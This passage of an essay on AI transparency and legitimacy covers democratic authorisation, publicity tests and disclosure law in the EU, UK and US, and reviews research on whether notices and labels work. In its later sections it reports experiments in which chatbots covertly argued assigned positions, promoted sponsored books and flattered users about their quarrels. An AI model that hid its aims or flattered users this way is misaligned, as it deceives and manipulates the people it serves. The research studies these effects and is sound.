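This division of labour is harder to maintain when a technical setting decides a moral question. The cut-off for defendants, for example, determines how many people a court will wrongly detain to prevent a given number of crimes. If a legislature left that choice entirely to a statistician, it would authorise the program without deciding the question people disagree about. It could instead set a maximum rate of wrongful detention and let the statistician find the best program that meets it.

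Stone and Mittelstadt, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, say that democratic authorisation requires clear proposals from candidates, voters who have the information to judge those proposals, and ways of contesting decisions afterwards. For AI, voters would probably need to know what an organisation uses a system for, what kinds of information the system takes in, who designed it, and who is responsible for its mistakes. They probably wouldn't need to know whether it had ever judged them personally.

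Few systems meet even this standard. Most UK residents in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had never heard of software that assesses benefit claims, so it is hard to say the electorate has approved it. Elected representatives may not have approved it either. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research showing that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduce such systems at their own discretion. Lazar compares authorising someone to use power in secret with consenting to an act without knowing what it is.

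Even a well-informed vote might not make a system legitimate for the people it affects most. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that an elected government can still oppress a group if it gives the group's views no weight. They want affected people, especially those in disadvantaged groups, to have an effective voice in developing AI systems. Himmelreich objects that participation creates its own injustices because it takes resources, and the most marginalised people have the least time and money to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants, but they concede that some benefit claimants are too unwell to contribute. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight for a similar reason, to avoid placing a heavy burden on citizens.

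The two sides are closer than they sound, since both would work through existing institutions. Himmelreich wants to make the existing administration more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt want to rely on existing legislatures and regulators. Both proposals depend on someone in those institutions knowing about the AI system.

Stone and Mittelstadt admit that real democracies fall well short of equal influence, because wealth and education give some people more say. They answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect vote confers some of it.

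### Could the policy survive being known?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if a ruler has to hide it because announcing it would turn everyone against it. Rawls later set a stronger condition, that citizens of a just society know the basic principles that govern them and know that the others accept them too. A secret policy can pass Kant's test if announcing it wouldn't turn everyone against it, but secret principles can't meet Rawls's condition.

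Neither of them required a government to publish every detail of its work. The police can say that they use unmarked cars without saying where the cars are. The general policy has to be one the government could make public, but it may include keeping certain details secret.

Fraud detection is the hard case for this test. A welfare office has good reason to hide the warning signs its software looks for, but not the software itself. It could announce that software uses certain kinds of records to select claims for investigation, and that the office keeps the exact signs secret to stop people from evading detection. Honest claimants have a reason to accept this, because fraud uses up money meant for people like them. The system therefore passes the test, even though no claimant can tell whether it has selected her.

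The shop that charged Joan an extra £30 does worse. If it announced that it raises prices for customers who seem to be in a hurry, those customers would learn to browse slowly or go elsewhere. It also could not claim that keeping quiet protects honest customers.

An organisation might make nearly any policy acceptable to publish by describing it vaguely, for instance as "measures against fraud". The Dutch tax authority, for example, used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator when it checked claims for childcare benefit. Publishing that indicator would have made people angry, but it would not have helped anyone to cheat, since a claimant can hardly change her nationality to avoid an investigation. An organisation can reasonably hide a risk indicator because people would evade it, but not because they would object to it.

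People could both evade and object to some warning signs if they knew about them. Lazar argues that the public can receive an explanation through its representatives. The armed forces cannot explain their AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but they can explain them in a secure setting to the elected representatives who oversee the military. A welfare office could do the same with its list of warning signs. Lazar thinks that other considerations may sometimes override the demand for explanation, but that the risk of people gaming a system is mostly a reason to choose carefully who receives the explanation.

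Passing Kant's publicity test does not make a policy just. Kant recognised that a ruler who is strong enough doesn't need to hide his plans. If every lender scored applicants on their shopping, the lenders could announce the practice and lose hardly any customers.

### A duty to explain, owed to the public

Lazar argues that publicity creates a duty to explain. When the stakes are high and an organisation uses power to govern, it must explain enough for a reasonably competent citizen to work out whether it is following proper procedures and has the authority to decide.

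Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. Neither she nor anyone else can check that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried but failed to give him authority over her.

On Lazar's account, organisations owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, but also to the people they decide about. They don't have to explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to do so when asked. The explanation should cover the rules the system applies, the evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result. It should also identify the people responsible and trace their authority back to the public. It doesn't have to cover the mathematics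 inside the model.

Explaining a system to the public's representatives suits hidden systems better than individual consent does. If Joan's welfare office explained its software properly to parliament, its power over her might be legitimate even if she never heard about the software. She would still need to know more to contest a decision, and Lazar counts the chance to see the evidence and defend oneself as part of proper procedure.

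One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most people would choose a medicine that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has advantages that other uses of AI often lack. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts he will reoffend, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

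Another objection is that power might be legitimate even if nobody can tell. Suppose a fire destroys all the ballots and records just after officials have counted an election honestly. The winner still seems entitled to take office. If so, Lazar is wrong to treat publicity as part of legitimacy itself, and it is better understood as the way people find out whether power is legitimate. This makes little practical difference for a welfare office, because it cannot expect people to accept a claim to authority that nobody can check.

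The duty is less demanding for private companies that do not govern anyone. Governing, in Lazar's sense, means settling and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Social media companies do this when they decide which posts to remove. A small lender that chooses its own customers hardly governs anyone, although a program that nearly every lender used would come closer to doing so.

### What makes people think a decision is legitimate

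Researchers have also tested what makes people see an algorithm's decisions as fair or legitimate. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. The algorithm seemed fairer when the group could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. In a 2022 study by Martin and Waldman, people judged decisions made on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds to be illegitimate, whether the result was good or bad for the person concerned. When the grounds were acceptable, they judged decisions more legitimate if the result was good.

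These studies are useful evidence of what people care about. Wielinga and Buijsman interpret them, along with older research on courts, as showing that people want to be heard by decision-makers who take their needs seriously. They acknowledge other explanations, such as that people in Lee's study may have been reassured simply by finding that they could not improve on the algorithm's division.

The studies cannot show whether an organisation is entitled to decide, because people may be mistaken about that, as they were about Volkswagen. Participants in Lee's study would presumably have been just as reassured by a control that secretly did nothing, as long as they never tried to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt give several reasons to expect mistakes about AI in particular: software looks objective, companies keep its workings private, and people rarely question an institution they deal with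 every day. Participants in the experiments also know that there is an algorithm to judge, whereas people affected by a hidden system do not.

Perceived legitimacy still gives people some leverage over organisations. Companies need public support to keep operating, and Stone and Mittelstadt cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple as examples of how losing that support can force change.

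### Citizens' panels

A citizens' jury gives a small group of ordinary people time and expert evidence, then asks for their verdict. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator and a patient safety research centre in Manchester held two such juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared accurate AI systems that were hard to explain with less accurate ones that were easier to explain. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, they preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. Their votes fit Lazar's reply about medicine fairly well. The regulator drew on the findings in its 2020 guidance, but the verdicts were not binding.

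AI companies have since tried something similar. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in governing generative AI, but said the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and concluded that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They suggest that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, but still decided for itself what to use in its products. These exercises were about how a chatbot should behave, not whether a lender or welfare office may use AI without telling people.

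Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, find that AI's opacity, its tendency to change and the resources it requires all hinder public involvement. A panel can reduce some of these obstacles because its members have a system explained to them before they judge it, but they then know more about it than the rest of the public. Their verdict is a form of hypothetical consent, since it is evidence of what the public would think if it had the same knowledge. If 18 panel members agree to a welfare office's software, they have not agreed on behalf of the claimants.

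A panel's verdict would carry more weight if an elected body had to respond to it. A council that wanted to use AI on benefit claims could describe the system to a panel that included claimants, much as researchers consult a community before a trial of emergency treatment. It could promise in advance either to follow the panel's verdict or to defend its refusal and vote on it in public. Individual councillors would then have to take public responsibility for the system, and claimants who objected would know whom to vote against.

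## What must people be told under current law?

A council can promise to explain its software to claimants, but most organisations disclose only what the law requires. No general rule in Europe or America requires an organisation to tell people whenever AI affects them. Instead, laws require disclosure in particular situations, such as when a machine decides alone, a lender refuses a loan, a chatbot starts a conversation or a shop adjusts a price. What Joan must be told depends on which of these happened to her and where she lives. It also depends on the date, because the European Union has postponed some of its most important rules.

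### When software decides alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

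Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects their data, or within a month if the data came from somewhere else. Article 15 lets anyone ask for the same information later.

A German case made it harder for lenders to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving information from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision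 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and the lender did not know how the score worked.

The judgment matters for Joan if an outside company scores her and her lender rejects nearly everyone who scores below a cut-off. Article 22 probably doesn't apply if staff weigh the score against her payslips and often overrule it, though the Court did not say how often they would have to do so.

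### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. A mathematical formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that the software would have approved her loan if she had had five years of credit history instead of two.

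The purpose of explaining an automated decision is to enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated* (2025) explains.

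This is a demanding standard, and close to the comparison with a typical applicant that would have made Kim and Routledge's explanations useful. But the customer had to ask for an explanation, and few people will ask about software they have never heard of.

### Changes in Britain, and proposals in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. Since February 2026, British organisations have had much more freedom to let software make significant decisions alone. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must still give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. A lender can therefore usually refuse a loan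 automatically without the applicant's consent, but it must still tell her about the decision.

The EU may move part of the way in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments were also uneasy. The Council of the EU, through which they negotiate, restored the prohibition in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April. It also added that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This addition would make it easier for a lender to refuse Joan automatically without asking for her explicit consent.

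None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February.

### When AI helps a human to decide

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to tell people about AI-mediated decisions. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a "high-risk" system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, sorting job applications and judging eligibility for public benefits. The duty applies even when a clerk is involved in the decision, so it would cover many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

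The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

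The amended Act also has an exemption for older systems. It will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before December 2027 only if someone later makes a significant change to the system's design. The preamble extends this exemption to further copies of the same model. A bank could therefore install a 2027 scoring program in 2029 and never have to tell applicants about it under the AI Act, provided the design stayed the same. Joan's lender uses software that adjusts its rules every month, and it is unclear whether these adjustments would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age, so benefit claimants can expect a notice eventually.

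Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. *EU AI Act Article 86* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev), a guide written before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amendment did not change that date, but it may have left the right without effect for now. Every high-risk system now in use came into service before December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. Read literally, the exemption means nobody can yet use Article 86 against a lender or employer. A court might interpret it more favourably to applicants, but they would be unwise to count on that.

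### When an American lender refuses

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but it has regulated refusals of credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

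Under the official commentary on these rules, a lender must disclose the real reason for its decision, such as the age of the car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. But it need not explain how the factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived there too briefly.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. If the refusal was based on information from another outside source, such as a shop, the Act lets her ask in writing what kind of information it was.

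These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so the lender cannot avoid them by involving a clerk and does not have to mention software in the letter. An American applicant may learn that her purchases counted against her and still think a person reviewed them.

### One refused loan in two legal systems

Suppose Joan applies for her car loan in Vienna, or instead in Ohio. In both cases, software refuses her and no employee looks at the application.

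In Vienna, Joan also benefits from a newer consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply through their own laws from 20 November 2026. If a lender rejects an applicant after an assessment that involved automated processing, it must tell her about the processing and that she can have a human review the assessment. This applies even if software only assisted the assessment. The directive also limits lenders to relevant information about an applicant's finances, so the Viennese lender may not be allowed to use Joan's shopping records.

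| When | What Joan learns in Vienna | What Joan learns in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | That software decides alone, roughly how, and with what consequences, usually from a privacy notice | Nothing about the software |
| With the refusal | That the assessment was automated, and how to get a human review and contest the decision | The main reasons or her right to ask for them, any credit score used, and the name of the credit agency |
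| If she asks afterwards | Which of her data the lender used and how, normally within a month | The reasons, if the letter left them out, and the kind of information that came from other outside sources |
| Whether she can refuse the software | Yes, if the lender relies on her consent. Otherwise she can only ask for a human afterwards | Only by not applying |

The Viennese lender must tell Joan, without being asked, that software was involved, but she has to request a full account of her own result. The Ohio lender must give reasons for the result but doesn't have to mention the software. Ohio's letter may help her more if she wants to correct a mistake or improve her chances next time, but it comes after the decision, too late for consent. Only the notice in Vienna comes in time, and she has to read it to learn about the software.

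### Job applicants and workers

American states have gone further than the federal government on hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment, promotion and dismissal. New York City also requires notices to candidates and audits of the software.

From 1 January 2027, rules under California's privacy act will require larger businesses to tell people before software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human in important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and loans. People will often be able to opt out, but a business need not offer this if it lets them appeal to a human. Employers also need not offer it for some hiring software that works as intended and does not discriminate. The privacy act exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal law, so Californians applying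 for loans will probably gain less than those applying for jobs. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions in 2024, but by 2025 its legislators had postponed it while they debated changes.

Few hiring rules require consent. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain the AI they use to analyse video interviews and to get the applicant's agreement first. American employers also need written permission to obtain a background report from an outside agency. But in most states, employers can have AI rank an applicant's CV without permission, although the ranking may matter more than a background report.

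In Europe, drivers and couriers who work through apps have a stronger claim to information than most job applicants. An EU directive on platform work requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that take or support decisions such as those on pay and job allocation. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. The requirement would probably cover the software that calculates a driver's premium. It is less clear whether it would cover Uber's choice to remove the figures from its map and leave the colours, because that steered drivers without deciding anything about them.

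### Conversations, prices and feeds

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists its four subjects: AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated content so that machines can recognise it. Suppliers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025.

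A notice of this kind discloses that a chatbot is artificial, but not what its owner wants from the conversation. The chatbots in the book experiment could have introduced themselves as AI and still favoured the sponsored titles. Advertising law may require a shop to disclose the sponsorship, but a company that promotes its own opinions or products without outside payment may have to disclose little.

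Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated means. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." That notice beside the washing machine would have given Joan a reason to look elsewhere, even without revealing what her neighbour would pay. Britain left the EU before the European rule took effect and has no equivalent, so the shop did not have to tell Joan her price was personalised.

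The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms, except the smallest, to set out in their terms the main factors that determine what users see. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. If a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules, it must tell the person who posted it why and whether it used automated means. It does not have to tell the people who would otherwise have seen the post.

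China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to tell users conspicuously that they use such algorithms and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. This informs people better than a paragraph in the terms of service. But the same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream" values, and turning off personalisation does not remove that influence.

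### Consent, notice or nothing

European law requires companies to get consent more often for collecting data than for using it to influence someone. An EU resident may click through several cookie banners in a day without anyone asking whether software may set her prices. The Commission proposed letting people record their choice once, for instance in their browser, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the national governments rejected this in October. They preferred to lengthen the list of purposes for which websites need no consent.

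The main exception is political advertising. Since October 2025, anyone in the EU who uses personal data to target political advertisements online has needed explicit consent for that use from the people whose data it is. The rule covers influence on voters even when no decision is made about any of them, but it would not cover a chatbot that argued for a policy in an ordinary conversation, unless the argument counted as advertising.

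| Situation | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses a loan | Notice, and explicit consent unless a contract or law allows it | Reasons afterwards |
| AI helps an employer to choose applicants | Notice from December 2027, with older systems exempt | Notice in some states; consent for AI analysis of video interviews in Illinois |
| A person talks to a chatbot | Notice, unless it is obvious | Notice in some states and situations |
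| A shop personalises a price | Notice | Notice in New York |
| A platform ranks a feed | Explanation in the terms; an unprofiled version on the largest platforms | No general federal rule |
| A writing assistant's suggestions lean one way | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Joan's letter to the council falls into the last row. She knows the assistant is AI, so she would learn nothing new from a notice. The AI Act also exempts tools that assist with standard editing from marking their output. Nobody decided anything about her, so there is no decision to explain. The law also does not require the company to check whether its suggestions soften complaints.

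The AI Act prohibits some hidden influence, whether or not people consent to it. Since February 2025, companies may not supply or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Most of the influences in the experiments fall below that threshold, since a reader who ends up with a sponsored novel has not suffered significant harm. Harm to a group also counts, so a regulator could in theory object to an assistant that weakened thousands of complaints to councils, although probably only the company would have the data to prove it.

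## Do notices and labels given to individuals work?

New York's law on personalised prices would have required the shop to display one sentence beside Joan's washing machine. The sentence would have helped her only if the shop had obeyed the law and she had noticed the sentence, understood that a neighbour might pay less, and been able to find a better price. Most disclosure rules likewise depend on whether the organisation complies and whether people notice the disclosure, understand it and can act on it. Researchers can measure each of these four steps separately.

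A failure at any step limits everything after it. Suppose that 80% of the people affected by an AI system deal with an organisation that complies with the rule. Of those people, 40% see the notice. Half of those who see it understand it, and 10% of those who understand it act on it. The share who act is then

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

These numbers are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any real notice. Perfect compliance would raise the result to only 2%, while persuading 60% of those who understand the notice to act would raise it to 9.6%.

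The last step is the hardest to interpret, because a person who understands a notice and does nothing may be happy with the decision. Her inaction counts as consent only if she could have refused. Researchers can partly test this by making refusal easier and seeing whether more people refuse. If they do, some of the people who did nothing before were not expressing agreement.

### Terms of service

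Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms let the company share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent missed these clauses. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join", and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would take about half an hour to read.

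The law professor Sovern notes that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class, who may have had less reason to read carefully than someone signing a mortgage. But hardly any of the software buyers in the study that Pasquale and Carter cite opened the licence agreement. Reading the terms would also have gained the students little, because they could only accept them or stay out. European platforms may use their terms of service to explain how they rank posts, but this evidence suggests that hardly any users will learn about the ranking that way.

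### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Advertisers use some cookies to follow people from site to site, and European law requires the visitor's consent for these. Researchers have studied the resulting consent banners closely, and their findings are some of the best evidence on how notices work in practice.

In four audits, researchers used software to check cookie banners on large numbers of sites. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) covered British sites. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) and *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covered much of Europe. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), Clarke and Mehrnezhad visited popular and less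 popular sites from Britain in May 2026.

| Audit | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues (2020) | 680 British sites using the five most popular banner suppliers | 11.8% met minimal legal requirements |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | 97,000 sites popular in the EU and UK | 56.7% of notices gave no way to refuse |
| Nouwens and colleagues (2025) | 254,148 sites in 31 countries | 15% were minimally compliant |
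| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | 2,061 sites | At least 50% of notices broke a British rule |

The table does not show a trend because each team set its own tests, but no team found compliance anywhere near the 80% in the hypothetical example.

Visitors to a website can see whether its cookie banner has a reject button, but not whether the site obeys it. Bouhoula and colleagues estimated that 65.4% of the sites that let visitors refuse probably went on collecting their data afterwards. More popular sites were more likely to offer a reject button and also more likely to ignore it. A visitor could therefore understand a banner and refuse without changing what the site does.

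Direct pressure from a regulator can change this. In January 2025 the ICO (2025), Britain's data protection regulator, said it had raised concerns with 134 of the country's 200 most popular sites. By December it had tested the top 1,000 and reported that 979 had passed, only 415 of them without intervention. The other 564 improved after the regulator sent letters, opened investigations or, in 17 cases, issued preliminary enforcement notices.

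Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence in their 2025 study that guidance and fines affected compliance. The two findings are compatible if general guidance has little effect but a letter about a particular site has a large one. Clarke and Mehrnezhad ran their audit five months after the regulator's announcement and still found violations in half of the notices, but they had deliberately drawn two thirds of their sample from outside the 1,000 most popular sites in a worldwide ranking. Sites probably comply better when a regulator is testing them individually.

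Whether people see a banner depends partly on where it is. *(Un)informed Consent*, a 2019 study, tested banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Only 2.9% of visitors clicked anything on a banner when it was a thin bar at the top of the page, compared with 37.1% when it was a box in the bottom left corner. These figures understate how many people noticed the banner, since some must have seen it without clicking. Blind users face a further obstacle. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found that screen-reading software could read 95% of the notices aloud, but announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded.

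People's choices depend heavily on how many clicks it takes to refuse. In a field experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the reject button from the first page of a consent banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports a similar effect of 20 to 30 points. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed more than 20 million choices recorded by one banner supplier. Over 60% of people refused when they could do so with one click, and about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one. The designs varied between countries, so national differences may explain part of this larger gap.

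Jha and colleagues think that most people, whether they accepted or rejected, just wanted the banner to go away. If so, neither click is good evidence of whether a person consents. But someone who rejects out of impatience keeps her data to herself and can change her mind later, whereas someone who accepts out of impatience has given permission she never meant to give.

The default also affects how many people consent. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) report that, in the German experiments, acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the consent boxes were already ticked. Leaving a box ticked doesn't show what a visitor wants, and the EU's top court has ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

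### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The question takes the same form in every app, with one button to allow tracking and one to refuse. Unless the person allows tracking, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise her across apps.

Estimates of how many people allow tracking range from about a quarter to just under half, partly because some analysts count people who never saw the question. The refusals hurt the advertising business. Meta, which owns Facebook, told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

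The prompt does well at all four steps, mainly because Apple controls the phone and can withhold the identifier from apps, whereas a website can ignore a click on "reject". Even so, Kollnig and colleagues found in 2022, after comparing versions of 1,759 British apps from before and after the change, that many still collected other details that could identify a phone. A few used a shared substitute identifier, against Apple's rules. Apple also sells advertising, so it may have had reasons beyond its customers' privacy for designing the prompt, and France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025 over the way it had introduced it.

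The tracking prompt does not state what an AI system will do with the data. Someone who allows tracking to see more relevant advertisements may not realise that the same data could help a shop guess that she is in a hurry.

### Explanations on advertisements

Some advertisements carry an explanation of why the person is seeing them. Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's explanations in 2018 by buying advertisements aimed at volunteers, then comparing the characteristics they had selected with what Facebook told the volunteers. Each explanation mentioned at most one characteristic, usually the one that the most people shared. Suppose an advertiser targets smartphone users who are interested in debt advice. One of them might learn only that she was selected for using a smartphone, and not that she was also selected for her interest in debt advice.

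Even an accurate notice can fail if people misunderstand it. In 2012 Leon and colleagues showed 1,505 people advertisements with icons and phrases that advertisers use to disclose tracking. About half remembered the advertisements, but only 12% correctly remembered the wording of the disclosure. Most thought clicking on the disclosure would make more advertisements pop up. More people believed they could click to buy advertising than understood that they could opt out.

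Explanations that people understand can change their behaviour. Kim, Barasz and John found in 2019 that people became less interested in a product when they learned that the advertiser had tracked them on other websites or guessed something about them. Learning that the advertiser had used information they supplied themselves did not put them off in the same way. Advertisers therefore have a commercial reason to be vague about tracking and guessing.

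### Labels on AI messages

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing that AI wrote a message changes how much it persuades people. The researchers had a language model write arguments for four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one argument. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

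The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels made no detectable difference to this effect. Compared with no label, the AI label changed it by 0.11 points, and the data are consistent with a change between a fall of 1.7 points and a rise of 2.0. The AI label seemed to matter only among older people, who were slightly less persuaded when they thought AI rather than a human had written the argument.

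*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that the label had just as little effect on 1,500 British adults in the chatbot experiment on 60 policy issues. Inattention doesn't explain this, because 97.8% remembered the label. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even falsely remembered seeing a label. The label therefore passed the first three steps but gave people almost no new information.

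The notice that halved persuasion in that experiment quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it had to argue for and the order to hide its aim. This is the most useful lesson for lawmakers in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, but a company would have to tell the truth about its instructions, and people might stop paying attention after seeing many such notices. The experiment also tested all parts of the notice together, so it did not show which part reduced persuasion.

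Most readers in the study by Gallegos and colleagues learned something new from the label, since only 31% of those without one thought that AI had written the message. The researchers suggest that the label made no difference because the arguments relied on facts and evidence that readers could judge for themselves. If so, readers can reasonably ignore the label. Evidence about student athletes is no worse because an AI collected it, provided that it is accurate and the AI has not left out the other side.

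The effect of flattery is harder to defend. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. A control group saw no banner, while everyone else had one above the conversation throughout. Some people read only that the chatbot was an AI, and others read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third group also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

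The plain AI banner changed nothing. Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who had read no warning. A small benefit is still possible, because the uncertainty in some comparisons extends slightly beyond the smallest effect the researchers had decided to look for, but a large one is very unlikely.

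Salvi and colleagues also found that when their chatbots promoted sponsored books, the warning and labels helped readers detect the sponsorship but did little to change what they chose. The researchers concluded that disclosures copied from online shopping are not enough. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of a representative British sample, found that an AI label made readers think an article less accurate but had limited effects beyond this.

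### The cost of being honest

An organisation may also lose trust by disclosing that it uses AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, writes that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that a human had reviewed the AI's work, and when disclosure was compulsory. It fell even more when someone else exposed the use of AI.

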